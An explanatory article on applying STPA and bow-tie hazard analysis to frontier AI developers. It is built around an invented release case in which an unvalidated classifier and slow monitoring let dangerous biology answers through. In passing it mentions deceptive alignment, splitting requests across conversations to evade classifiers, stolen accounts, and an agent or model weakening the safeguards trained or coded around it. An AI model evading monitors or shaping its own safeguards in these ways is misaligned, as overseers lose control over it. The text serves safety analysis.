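# STPA and bow-tie diagrams applied to frontier AI hazards

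## Accident analysis and a model release at an AI developer

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering in which people work out, before an accident, how a system could do serious harm and what would prevent it. Engineers developed its methods for missiles, aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants. In recent years, two of these methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and the bow-tie diagram, have interested researchers who study frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In STPA, an analyst maps who or what controls a system and looks for commands that would make it dangerous. A bow-tie diagram shows one unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the protective measures in between.

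Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from other industries that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could use. They "recommended" bow-ties and gave STPA the weaker grade "encouraged", describing it as much more sophisticated and much more complicated. They left out techniques first devised to assess hardware reliability, though they thought these might become more relevant later.

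### Loss, hazard and component failure

A loss is an outcome that the stakeholders refuse to accept. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the usual guide to the method, includes death, injury, property damage, pollution, a failed mission and a leak of sensitive information. Managers, regulators or customers list the losses before the analysis begins, so any outcome they leave out will probably get no attention later.

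In STPA, a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the difference between a hazard and a loss with a nuclear power plant that releases radioactive material. Whether the release kills anyone depends on the wind and on how close people live. The plant's engineers can control the release but not the wind, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. The release is still a hazard when the wind blows out to sea.

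A component failure is a narrower event in which a part breaks or departs from its specification, such as a hydraulic line leaking or an engine stopping. Leveson and Thomas treat failures as possible causes of hazards and warn beginners not to list them as hazards, because an analyst who starts from "brake failure" easily overlooks the less obvious causes.

Some losses involve no failure. One of the handbook's examples comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device worked as designed when it disabled rental cars parked on moving ferries with their engines off. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

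### Three older methods

Component-failure analyses explain accidents by the failure of parts. A tank under pressure can illustrate the three best-known analyses. In Leveson and Thomas's chain of events, moisture gets into the tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the operating pressure bursts the tank, and the fragments injure people or damage equipment. The safeguards and numbers below are made up for illustration.

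Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) examines a system part by part. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail and gives each one a table row with its cause, its effect and the measures against it. For the tank wall, a row might list rupture as the failure, corrosion as the cause, fragments injuring people nearby as the effect, and inspecting the wall and keeping the inside dry as the measures. An extended version, FMECA, ranks the rows by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, so a wall with scores of 9, 3 and 4 gets 108 and ranks above a valve with 40. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) fills in such a row for AI. The component is the training meant to align a model with its developer's wishes. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share those wishes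 while it pursues other goals, and the cause is a training process that rewards answers that trick the human reviewers.

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and works down through its causes, joining them with AND gates where all are necessary and OR gates where any one is enough. For example, a tank ruptures if its wall is weak AND the pressure is high. The wall is weak if it has corroded OR if the manufacturer made it too thin. The analyst then uses the tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. Here they are corrosion with high pressure, and a thin wall with high pressure. High pressure appears in both, so money is better spent on preventing it. Where failures are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate, and for rare failures they roughly add at an OR gate. If corrosion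 and a thin wall each have a chance of 1 in 1,000 in a given year, and high pressure has a chance of 1 in 100, the tank ruptures with a probability of about 0.002 × 0.01, or 1 in 50,000 a year.

An event tree runs forwards from one initiating event and splits at each safeguard into two paths, which AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines as the safeguard's success and its failure. If the tank ruptures, for example, the blast wall may stop the fragments, and if it doesn't, the fence may have kept people out of range. The probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities along its path. If the blast wall fails one time in ten and the fence one time in five, one rupture in fifty injures somebody. Multiplying this by the fault tree's rupture frequency gives one injury in 2.5 million years of operation. Analysts often combine the two methods in this way, as Touzet and colleagues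 note, using the event tree for the sequence and fault trees for the probability that each safeguard fails.

According to Leveson and Thomas, the multiplication is valid only if the parts operate independently, each part behaves in the system as it does alone, there are no feedback loops between parts, and failures are statistically random. They accept these conditions as close enough to true for the electromechanical equipment of earlier decades, but not for software or people. A program with a wrong requirement does the same wrong thing whenever the same circumstances come up, rather than failing occasionally at a steady rate. Leveson and Thomas also make the larger claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and a good deal more, but they are judging their own method, so the claim needs independent evidence.

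### Where STPA and bow-ties came from

STPA grew out of systems theory, which scientists and engineers developed after the Second World War for systems too complicated to understand piece by piece. Engineers first used the theory in the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, based an accident model on it called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. For example, safe separation between aircraft is a property of the whole system, and air traffic control has to impose it. If every airline chose its own times and routes, too many planes would reach Chicago at five in the afternoon. STPA applies this model before an accident, in four steps from naming the losses to explaining how unsafe commands could come about. Leveson and Thomas published their STPA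 handbook in March 2018. A related method, CAST, applies the model to accidents that have already happened.

The bow-tie's origin is less certain. *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, an account from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, connects it with David Gill of the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). One colleague remembered Gill presenting the technique on a company course in 1975, and the 1979 course notes included his paper on it. Some of this account was recalled decades later. The Chemical Engineer's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* dates the invention to the late 1970s and says the diagrams probably descended from the earlier cause-consequence diagram and were first called "butterfly diagrams".

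According to a UK government news story, *BowTie*, the method entered mainstream use after the 1988 disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, when Shell adopted it as its company standard. An ICI engineer quoted in the IChemE account recalls showing it, with Gill, to Shell staff in the Netherlands in 1991. The main guide, *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, and Britain's Energy Institute, lists aviation, rail, mining, nuclear power and healthcare among the other fields that use the diagrams. A bow-tie joins a fault tree and an event tree at a central event, usually without the logic gates.

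### Two meanings of "hazard"

People trained in one tradition can easily misread the other, because the two use the word "hazard" to mean different things. For CCPS, a hazard is an operation, activity or material with the potential to cause harm, such as petrol in a storage tank. The UK Civil Aviation Authority, which teaches bow-ties to airlines, gives the example of driving on a busy motorway. It adds that such hazards are often part of normal operations, and that eliminating them may be neither possible nor desirable.

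Leveson and Thomas count a state as a hazard only if the system should never enter it. Two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation are a hazard. "Aircraft in flight" is not, they write, even though it could lead to a loss in bad enough conditions, because nobody would build aircraft that had to be kept from flying.

From here on, "hazard" alone has the STPA meaning, and "hazard source" has the bow-tie meaning. For example, a model that can give accurate instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen is a hazard source. A chat service that delivers those instructions to a user is in a hazardous state. Writers on AI use "hazard" inconsistently. Touzet and colleagues define a hazard as the source of risk and treat a model's capabilities as a proxy for it, but their outline of STPA uses "system-level hazards" in Leveson's sense.

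### Inside a frontier developer

An AI developer has few parts like a tank's wall or valve. The analyses refer mostly to activities, each with people or programs in charge of it.

A model release begins with training, in which engineers fit billions or trillions of numerical parameters to data and then adjust the model further, often using human ratings of its answers. Touzet and colleagues stress that the developer has no complete blueprint of the model's internal logic, because nobody wrote it. This is a problem for any method that looks for departures from a specification. A developer cannot fully specify what a model should answer to every possible question the way it can specify how many servers should be running.

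Developers and outside specialists evaluate a model by testing what it can do, including its dangerous abilities, and how it tends to behave. Koessler and Schuett report that before releasing GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources. Managers use the results of such tests to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. Koessler and Schuett also cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that such companies should assess risks before deployment, and 94% agreed that they should do so before training.

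Safeguards are the protections around a released model. Training can make the model refuse certain requests, and other safeguards operate outside the model. A classifier is a separate program that blocks requests or answers it scores as dangerous, and a rate limit caps how much one account can use the service. Users get around rate limits by opening several accounts or stealing access keys, so developers also monitor the service after release, using automated alerts for abnormal use and human reviewers, and can suspend accounts. If they find a serious problem, they can roll back the model, returning users to the earlier version.

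A tool-using agent is a model with software that lets it run code, browse the web or send messages over many steps with little human input. Because the agent issues its own commands, an analyst may have to treat it as one of the system's controllers. Developers also use agents for their own coding and research (internal deployment), and a decision about public release may come too late to control the hazards of that use.

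Many developers also publish a safety framework, a document that lists the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards and the tests the company intends to run. Outsiders who want to analyse a developer often have little other information.

### The release case

The following case is invented, and its figures describe no real developer. They are round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

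A developer runs a public chat service with 2 million conversations a day and replaces the model behind it with a new version. The classifier that blocks dangerous biology answers stays unchanged, though the developer's engineers validated it only on the old version. A dangerous answer gets through once per million conversations with the old version and once per 100,000 with the new one. Reviewers learn the rate once a week, and a rollback takes one day.

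| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers that get through, per million conversations | 1 | 10 |
| Per day | 2 | 20 |
| In the 7 days before the reviewers' report | 14 | 140 |
| In the 8 days before a rollback is complete | 16 | 160 |

The last row assumes that the report arrives a full week after the release, that managers order the rollback at once, and that the new version serves everyone until the rollback is complete. Under these assumptions, 160 dangerous answers reach users, 144 more than the old version would have let through in the same time. A single day's count would be enough to show the rise from two dangerous answers a day to twenty. The week's delay comes from the reporting schedule, so more data would not shorten it.

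These are counts of answers, not deaths. Most people who receive such an answer may be students or testers probing the service. Whether an answer leads to a loss depends on who asked and on that person's skills and equipment. The developer has about as little control over these factors as a nuclear plant's engineers have over the wind.

Touzet and colleagues describe a similar situation in their outline of STPA, in which an automated policy checker lets a laboratory protocol through after a user disguises the request, and the human override comes late. The release case can occur without any user trying a new trick. On the day of the change, the classifier runs the same code as the day before, the reviewers keep to their schedule, and the rollback would work if anyone ordered it.

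## How STPA works, step by step

STPA has four steps: the analyst names the losses and hazards, maps the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions, and explains how each of those actions could come about. Leveson and Thomas prefer to start before engineers have settled the design, when changes are still easy to make. The method also works on systems already in use, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), one of the published applications to frontier AI. In the release case, the classifier, the reviewers and the rollback already exist, and the analyst wants to know whether together they keep dangerous answers from reaching users. The case and the details added below are invented.

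### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

Suppose the developer's managers name two losses. In L-1, people die or fall ill because somebody used the service's answers to make a pathogen. In L-2, users' private conversations leak. L-2 is unrelated to biology, but the risk of a leak affects the decision to roll back because an old version may have a security flaw that the new one fixes.

The analyst then writes the hazards. Each one names the system, a condition it must not be in, and the losses that could follow. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards and advise against using the word "unsafe" in them, since a hazard should spell out what "unsafe" means. The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint.

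| Hazard | Loss | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The service gives users dangerous biology answers | L-1 | The service must not give users dangerous biology answers |
| H-2: The service runs a model on which nobody has validated the safeguards | L-1 | The service must run only models on which engineers have validated the safeguards |
| H-3: The service shows one user's conversations to another | L-2 | The service must not show one user's conversations to another |

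*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) lists a hazard much like H-2 for coding agents used inside an AI developer: safeguards that do not match the deployed model's capabilities. In the release case, the service is in this hazardous state as soon as the new version goes live, before it has given anyone a dangerous answer.

A constraint at this stage shouldn't name a solution. "Reviewers must report every day" would be premature, because there may be better ways to notice a problem. Leveson and Thomas also use a second form of constraint, for when the hazard occurs anyway. In this example, if the service gives users dangerous answers, the developer must detect and stop this within a set time.

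Under H-1, the old version also breaks the constraint, because it lets through two dangerous answers a day. The managers can either call the old version hazardous too or write down a rate they will accept, but STPA does not specify what that rate should be. In this example, they accept two a day and record this as an assumption.

### Step 2: the control structure

The control structure is a map of who or what controls each process. Controllers with more authority go higher, commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. Each controller has a decision rule and a process model, which is what it believes about the process it controls. For ordinary software, a "belief" is a stored value, such as "the aircraft has landed".

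Feedback keeps the process model accurate. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, though the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. When a real aircraft brakes to a stop, its nose dips slightly. The simulator's software left out the dip, so pilots did not feel that they had stopped and kept pressing. Adding the dip to the software was a better remedy than stronger pedals, which would have treated only the symptom.

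The release case has four controllers.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | Process model on release day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release manager | Approve a limited or wide release; roll back | Tests of the new version without the classifier; the reviewers' weekly report | The new version is as safe to offer as the old one |
| Safeguards team | Retrain the classifier; change the score at which it blocks | Validation tests; the reviewers' weekly report | The classifier misses one dangerous answer per million conversations |
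| Classifier | Block an answer or let it through | The text of the request and the answer | Learned patterns that separate dangerous answers from harmless ones |
| Model | Answer or refuse | The user's messages | Whatever the model has picked up about the user's request and its purpose |

The conversation with the user sits below the model and is the process that all four controllers act on, directly or indirectly. In STPA, the reviewers count as a sensor, not a controller, because they measure and report but give no commands. The deployment software is an actuator because it moves users from one version to another when the manager orders it.

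To find out what feedback a controller needs, the analyst starts from its responsibilities. The release manager is responsible for approving only versions that the safeguards can handle, so the manager needs to know whether the safeguards team has validated the classifier on each version. Nothing in the manager's feedback column provides this information. Similarly, nobody tells the safeguards team that a new version is coming. Leveson and Thomas say that just drawing the diagram can make such flaws "painfully obvious".

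The map shows what commands and reports the designers intended. It doesn't assume that anybody obeys the commands or that the reports arrive.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

A command is unsafe only in some contexts, since engineers would leave out a command that always did harm. Every UCA therefore has to state the context, along with the controller, the action, how the action goes wrong, and the resulting hazard. The context has to describe actual conditions rather than the controller's beliefs about them. "The manager approves the release because the classifier seems to be working" is a badly written UCA because it includes a belief that caused the action, and analysts identify causes in the last step.

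For each control action, the analyst considers four ways it could create a hazard. The controller in this grid is always the release manager.

| | Withheld | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve wide release** | UCA-1: Does not approve wide release when the old version leaks conversations and the new one does not [H-3] | UCA-2: Approves wide release when nobody has validated the classifier on the new version [H-1, H-2] | UCA-3: Approves wide release before the reviewers have reported on a limited release [H-1] | Not applicable |
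| **Roll back** | UCA-4: Does not roll back when the new version lets through more dangerous answers than the old one [H-1] | UCA-5: Rolls back when the old version leaks conversations [H-3] | UCA-6: Rolls back more than two days after dangerous answers increase [H-1] | Not applicable |
| | | | UCA-7: Rolls back before the safeguards team has restored the classifier that it used with the old version [H-2] | |

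The last column is empty because both actions are single orders. Leveson and Thomas apply this type only to actions with a duration, such as holding down a brake, and they tell analysts to check every "not applicable". The rollback takes a day, but the manager orders it once. If the manager could pause it halfway, the cell would need an entry for stopping while some users are still on the new version.

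UCA-4 and UCA-5 can apply at the same time. If the new version lets through more dangerous answers and the old one leaks conversations, both rolling back and not rolling back are unsafe. Better judgement by the manager wouldn't help; the manager needs a third command, such as switching off all answers about biology. An analyst who looked only at whether the rollback works would have no reason to propose that third command.

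UCA-7 would arise if the safeguards team retrained the classifier for the new version and the manager later returned everyone to the old version for some other reason. The service would then run the old model behind a classifier that nobody has validated on it, the reverse of the original problem.

Leveson and Thomas do not let analysts drop a UCA just because there is a second safeguard, since in the worst case that safeguard may also be too weak or too slow. UCA-2 therefore stays in the analysis even though the manager can roll back. The release case supports this rule, as the rollback is complete only on the eighth day.

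Analysts can invert each UCA, as they did the hazards, to get a constraint on one controller. UCA-2 becomes the constraint that the release manager must not approve wide release until the safeguards team has validated the classifier on that version. This is more useful to a manager than the general constraint from the first step because it specifies who must do what.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", meaning that no fifth type of unsafe control action exists. That seems right, but it guarantees only that the analyst will ask when approving a release would be dangerous. The analyst could still miss a specific case, such as a classifier validated on the wrong version.

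### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action happens, or why a safe one has no effect. In the handbook, this step relies on long lists of possible causes. John Thomas later gave it more structure. His slides from an MIT tutorial, Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, cite a complaint that the earlier process felt "ad-hoc" beside the orderly search for UCAs. He sorts scenarios into four classes, according to where in the control loop things first go wrong:

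1. The controller receives correct feedback and makes a wrong decision.
2. The controller makes a wrong decision because the feedback is false, late or missing.
3. The controller gives the right command, but something prevents it from being carried out.
4. The command arrives, but the process does not respond as it should.

Classes 1 and 2 explain UCAs. For classes 3 and 4, the analyst assumes the controller gave the right command and looks for ways the same hazard could still occur. Here are the four classes for UCA-2 and UCA-6.

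| Class | UCA-2: approval with a classifier nobody has validated on the new version | UCA-6: rollback too late |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong decision on correct feedback | The safeguards team tells the manager that it has not tested the new version. The manager approves anyway, because company rules require only tests of the model itself. | The weekly report gives 20 dangerous answers a day. The manager puts the rise down to testers probing a new model, and waits for another report. |
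| 2. Wrong decision on faulty feedback | The manager sees a good validation result that does not say which version it covers. | The report comes once a week, so the manager does not learn of the rise for up to seven days. |
| 3. Correct action not carried out | The manager approves a release to 5% of users, but a wrong setting sends the new version to everyone. | The manager orders the rollback in time, but the deployment software misses the servers in one region. |
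| 4. Process not responding | Only 5% of users get the new version, but people who want dangerous answers seek out those accounts. | The old version is back, but it continues conversations that the new version began, dangerous passages included. |

For class 1, Thomas assumes that the controller gives an unsafe command despite correct feedback, and asks why it would do so. His example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed because its software switched off the descent engines in the air. The legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the sensors in the feet sent a brief signal that looked like a touchdown. Thomas starts from a simpler scenario, in which the software shuts down the engines even though its touchdown input correctly indicates that the lander is still in the air. Even without knowing about the vibration, an analyst can see from this scenario that the software must not cut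 the engines without an active landing signal. According to Thomas, the real software lacked this requirement, and the safety assessment, which used fault trees and FMECA, had overlooked it.

If the remedy isn't obvious, the analyst looks for more detailed causes. The quick way is to ask people who know the system, which Thomas reports took less than 15 minutes on one project. A more thorough analyst examines each part of the controller, including its responsibilities, its decision rule, its process model, and how it interprets what it receives. In the case of the manager who waits for another report, the fault is in the interpretation. The second report arrives on day 14 and the rollback is complete on day 15, by which time the service has given 300 dangerous answers. More accurate counting would not have helped, but the developer could set in advance the number of dangerous answers at which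 the manager must roll back.

Class 2 includes feedback that hasn't arrived yet. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), an earlier version of the tutorial, lists several ways a process model can go wrong, including a controller still using its initial belief. Leveson and Thomas give an example from TCAS, the system that warns pilots of a coming collision. It starts up with values that suit an aircraft on the ground, so if a pilot restarts it in flight, those values may be wrong. The release manager is in a similar position during the first week, because until the first report arrives, the manager's only figure is the old version's rate of one per million.

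A command that takes effect late can be worse than one that never takes effect. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who had locked the bomb bay door open with a mechanical interlock. People in the cockpit then gave the command to close it. The door stayed open until he released the interlock several hours later, then closed and killed him. A rollback order could similarly wait in a queue behind another change to the servers. If it takes effect after the safeguards team has retrained the classifier for the new version, it causes the mismatch in UCA-7, even though the order was correct when the manager gave it.

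Class 4 shows why a limited release may protect users less than its size suggests. If 5% of conversations go to the new version and dangerous requests are spread evenly, the new version lets through one dangerous answer a day. If half of the people who want such answers get access to accounts that have it, it lets through ten.

Leveson and Thomas warn against replacing such scenarios with a list of single causes, like "sensor failure" or "late report". A list doesn't show how the causes combine, and they consider it little different from an FMEA.

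### Delay as a cause

In the class 2 scenario for UCA-6, everyone follows the plan, but the developer still exceeds its own two-day limit because the plan allows eight days.

At 20 dangerous answers a day, the worst case depends only on the two delays:

dangerous answers = 20 × (days until the report + days for the rollback)

| Reports | Rollback | Dangerous answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | One day | 20 × (7 + 1) = 160 |
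| Weekly | Immediate | 20 × (7 + 0) = 140 |
| Daily | One day | 20 × (1 + 1) = 40 |
| Daily | Immediate | 20 × (1 + 0) = 20 |

Switching from weekly to daily reports prevents 120 answers, even with no change to the rollback, and brings the developer just within its limit. Making the rollback immediate while reports stay weekly prevents only 20, although an engineer might well start there because the rollback is the emergency measure.

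These figures are upper limits, which suits a worst-case method. If the new version went live on a random day of the reviewers' week, the wait for a report would average three and a half days, and the total would average 90 rather than 160. With daily reports, the total would average 30.

The developer could also reduce the 20 dangerous answers a day by giving the new version to only 5% of users for the first week. If dangerous requests were spread evenly, the new version would let through about seven dangerous answers before the report and one more during the rollback, for a total of eight instead of 160, even with the same slow reviewers. The evidence would be weaker, because these users would get only seven dangerous answers a week on average at the new rate, compared with 0.7 at the old rate. If the answers come at random and the manager rolls back after three or more, the manager will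 wrongly keep a version as bad as this one about 3% of the time, and will wrongly reject a version as good as the old one about equally often. For most developers, the reduction in dangerous answers would be worth the weaker evidence, provided that the people who want such answers aren't concentrated in the 5%.

Carlucci and colleagues derive a similar scenario for coding agents, in which the team that oversees safety can terminate an agent but might do so only after it has produced harmful output. They trace the delay both to signals that wait in a queue (a class 2 cause) and to slow decision procedures (a class 1 cause). A developer needs to know which cause is present, because faster monitoring won't speed up a slow decision procedure.

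### When a controller is a learned model

The handbook's running example is an automatic brake controller for an aircraft. The controller's process model is a short list of conditions, such as whether the aircraft has landed and whether the wheels are skidding. An engineer can name the sensor that reports each condition, and an analyst can ask, for each one, what would happen if the model had it wrong.

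Nobody can write such a list for the classifier. Like the model, it has no blueprint, because it learned from examples to tell dangerous answers from harmless ones. An analyst can test it on sample answers, but the results are good evidence only for similar answers. The new version of the model may phrase its answers differently or split them over several messages, and the old validation results would not show whether the classifier can still tell which are dangerous.

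*An STPA Primer* (2013) also describes ordinary software that does harm because its requirements are wrong. An analyst can find that kind of mistake by reading the requirements. But the classifier's requirement, to block dangerous biology answers, is correct. The problem is in what the classifier learned from its examples, which no document records.

People's beliefs aren't written down either, but an analyst can interview the release manager, read the company's procedures and look at past decisions. Questioning a model is less informative, because its explanation is another output and may not match what caused its behaviour. In the last step of the analysis, a scenario such as "The classifier misses the new version's answers because they are worded differently" is therefore a hypothesis, and the safeguards team has to test it by running the classifier on a large sample of those answers.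 The scenario is still worth writing because the team can use it to decide which test to run.

Carlucci and colleagues describe the same gap between a new model and monitors calibrated to the previous one. They found it with a different method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident.

A learned model can also be a controller and a controlled process at once, like the automation in an airliner, which takes commands from the crew and gives commands to the brakes and engines. In the release case, the classifier controls the model's answers while the model controls its side of the conversation. Unusually, a model may also be able to change its own controllers. The coding agent studied by Carlucci and colleagues takes instructions from a software engineer and writes code for the company. If that code includes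 the agent's safeguards, the agent has some control over them.

A small change would give the release case the same feature. Suppose the safeguards team saves time by having the new version label examples for the classifier's next round of training. The analyst should then draw the model twice, once below the classifier as the writer of answers and once above it as the labeller of examples. Labelling becomes a control action with its own row in the grid, and one of its UCAs is that the model labels a dangerous answer as harmless. If the model fails to recognise a certain kind of dangerous answer, it may both write such answers and teach the classifier to let them through, even without trying to weaken its safeguard.

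### No probabilities, no proof of completeness

STPA gives no probabilities. It can show that an approval without validation leads to a hazard, but not how often managers give such approvals or how many people would die as a result. Leveson and Thomas leave likelihood out on purpose. They say that some hazards that engineers dismissed as extremely unlikely on real projects turned out to have perfectly reasonable causes, and they cite psychological research showing that people are bad at estimating how likely rare events are.

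This leaves the developer without a full order of priorities. Each result traces back to a loss, so managers who care more about deaths than about leaks can put the UCAs linked to L-1 first. But five of the seven UCAs are linked to L-1, and STPA does not rank those five. Even the comparison between 160 and 40 dangerous answers depends on the rates in the case, so a developer that had not measured its rates could not make it. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their own findings because they had only public documents and thought estimates made from these would give a false impression of precision.

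An analyst also can't prove that an STPA is complete. Leveson and Thomas call their own guide to causes "almost surely incomplete" and tell readers not to use it as a checklist. Thomas thinks the formal structure of his four classes could allow mathematical proofs of properties such as coverage, but such a proof could cover only what is in the control structure, and the analyst decides what goes in. Suppose a sales director has promised customers a launch date and is pressuring the release manager. If the analyst has left the sales director out, a search that covers all four classes may still miss the pressure. Thomas also reports that the new approach found previously overlooked scenarios in every trial, but he is judging his own method, and finding more scenarios doesn't show that none remain. Two competent analysts may also draw different control structures from the same material, so Carlucci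 and colleagues describe their results as one defensible application of the method.

The search can also become very large. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a small system with 20 control actions has 80 UCAs if each action has one of each type, and 320 loss scenarios if each UCA has one of each class. Carlucci and colleagues had only seven control actions, but with a language model helping to write the scenarios, they ended up with about 250. They found these far too detailed to work with and had another instance of the model sort them into roughly 30 general ones. The shorter list is easier to read, but a scenario that didn't fit any of the groups could have been lost in the sorting.

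## How a bow-tie diagram is built

An STPA of even a small system can produce hundreds of loss scenarios, while a bow-tie fits on one page because it covers a single unwanted event. In *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book*, Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017) describe a bow-tie's main readers as the operators, technicians and managers of a hazardous site, who struggle to get through safety reports of several hundred pages. They advised on the CCPS guide, and they say the quality of existing bow-ties varies from "excellent to abysmal". Their rules are a useful standard for judging a diagram, though CCPS publishes "concept books" like this guide for techniques that are not yet standard practice or on which the industry has not yet agreed.

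### The elements

The example in this table is the petrol tank that Manton and colleagues use, with some details filled in.

| Element | Meaning | Petrol tank |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard source | An operation, activity or material that could cause harm | Storing petrol in a large tank at a fuel depot |
| Top event | The moment at which people lose control of the hazard source | Petrol overflows from the tank |
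| Threat | A cause that could bring about the top event | A pipeline delivers more petrol than the tank can hold |
| Preventive barrier | A measure that stops the threat from causing the top event | An alarm sounds at a high level and an operator closes the inlet valve |
| Consequence | A harm that could follow the top event | Petrol runs off the site and pollutes drinking water |
| Mitigative barrier | A measure that limits the consequence | A wall around the tank holds the spilled petrol |
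| Escalation factor | A condition that weakens a barrier | The alarm is broken and nobody has noticed |
| Degradation control | A measure against an escalation factor | Technicians test the alarm regularly |

A team builds the diagram in a workshop, starting with a description of the hazard source. *Bow Tie Methodology*, guidance from Australia's defence aviation regulator (DASA), explains that this description sets the scope of everything that follows. It should therefore include a scale and a place. Manton and colleagues reject "LPG" (liquefied petroleum gas) as too general and accept "storing 50 tons of LPG in a bullet" (a type of pressurised tank).

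The team then names the top event, which Manton and colleagues call the "oh no" moment. This event can happen before anyone is hurt. When a tank overflows, for example, operators still have time to stop the flow and keep people away.

The team identifies consequences before threats, because the causes are easier to define once the team has agreed how bad the event could be. It writes down the worst credible outcome, assuming there are no mitigative barriers.

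Threats have the strictest rules. Each one must be enough to cause the top event by itself if there are no barriers. It must also be specific enough for the analyst to identify barriers against it. For a car, "bad weather" is too vague because fog and ice need different barriers. A threat also can't be the failure or absence of a barrier. Manton and colleagues point out that failed brakes do nothing to a car parked in a garage, so the threat is driving at speed. The failed brakes are an escalation factor, or "degradation factor" in CCPS's newer terminology.

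### What counts as a barrier

CCPS requires every barrier to be effective, independent and auditable. An effective preventive barrier can stop its threat completely on its own, so it has to be strong enough and fast enough. A mitigative barrier may only reduce the harm. Manton and colleagues give the example of a water curtain against leaking ammonia, which might work for half of the possible wind directions and reduce the effects by 70% when it works. If every wind direction is equally likely, the average reduction is 35%.

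Barriers on the same path are independent if they have no significant common mode of failure, which is a single fault that would weaken two or more of them at once. Two alarms that share a level gauge, for example, are not independent.

To make barriers auditable, Manton and colleagues recommend recording who is responsible for each one, so that auditors know whom to interview. The site should also track each barrier's current condition and compare it with the design.

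An active barrier, one that has to do something when the threat arrives, also needs something to detect the problem, someone or something to decide what to do, and something to act. In a later paper on the guide, CCPS members call it a common mistake to count a fire pump as a barrier, because a pump can't detect a fire on its own. They also exclude training, audits and maintenance programmes. These can keep an operator or an alarm working, but they can't stop petrol from overflowing, so they are at most degradation controls.

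Without such rules, a diagram can end up with too many supposed barriers. One drilling contractor's bow-tie had 20 preventive and 32 mitigative "barriers", which could convince managers that an accident was practically impossible. Manton and colleagues expect two to five barriers on each path once a team applies the tests.

A barrier that passes the tests on paper can still fail in practice. A few months before the December 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, technicians took a tank's overfill switch out of service for maintenance and put it back incorrectly, so that it responded to a low fuel level instead of a very high one. The wall around the tank also failed when burning petrol melted the sealant between its concrete sections. A bow-tie drawn from the depot's design would have included both barriers.

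### The release case as a bow-tie

In the release case, the hazard source is a public chat service that handles 2 million conversations a day and uses a model that can explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen. The top event is that the deployed model gives a user seriously dangerous technical help. This first draft adds the approved biologists and the automated alert to the case.

| Threat or consequence | Proposed barriers |
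|---|---|
| **Threat 1:** A user asks outright how to make a pathogen | Refusal training; classifier |
| **Threat 2:** A user spreads the request over many harmless-looking conversations | Refusal training; classifier; automated alert that compares an account's conversations and suspends the account |
| **Threat 3:** Someone asks for dangerous help through the stolen account of a biologist whom the developer allows to ask about pathogens | Login code sent to the biologist's phone; automated alert that suspends the account after unusual use |
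| **Consequence 1:** The user makes the pathogen, and people fall ill or die | Suspension of the account before the user gets further help; DNA suppliers' refusal to fill suspicious orders |
| **Consequence 2:** The user publishes the wording that worked, and others use it to get the same help | New classifier rule against that wording; reviewers' report followed by a rollback |

Threat 2 has the most barriers, with three, but only the alert can stop it. The classifier checks one conversation at a time, and the model also has access only to the current conversation, so neither is effective if each conversation is harmless on its own. The alert is effective only if it suspends the account before the user has the last piece.

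The rollback is only part of a barrier. The reviewers detect the problem, the release manager decides whether to roll back, and the deployment software carries out the decision. Together these steps take up to eight days. The barrier can limit how many others copy the first user (consequence 2), but it doesn't affect consequence 1 because the first user already has the answer. The DNA suppliers might stop that user from making the pathogen, but the developer can't audit this barrier because it can't inspect the suppliers' checks.

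The diagram is the same for the old and new versions of the model, even though the top event happens twice a day with the old version and 20 times a day with the new one. An analyst records "nobody has validated the classifier on the new version" as an escalation factor on the classifier rather than as a threat, because it describes a weak barrier. A diagram that leaves out escalation factors would omit the central problem of the case.

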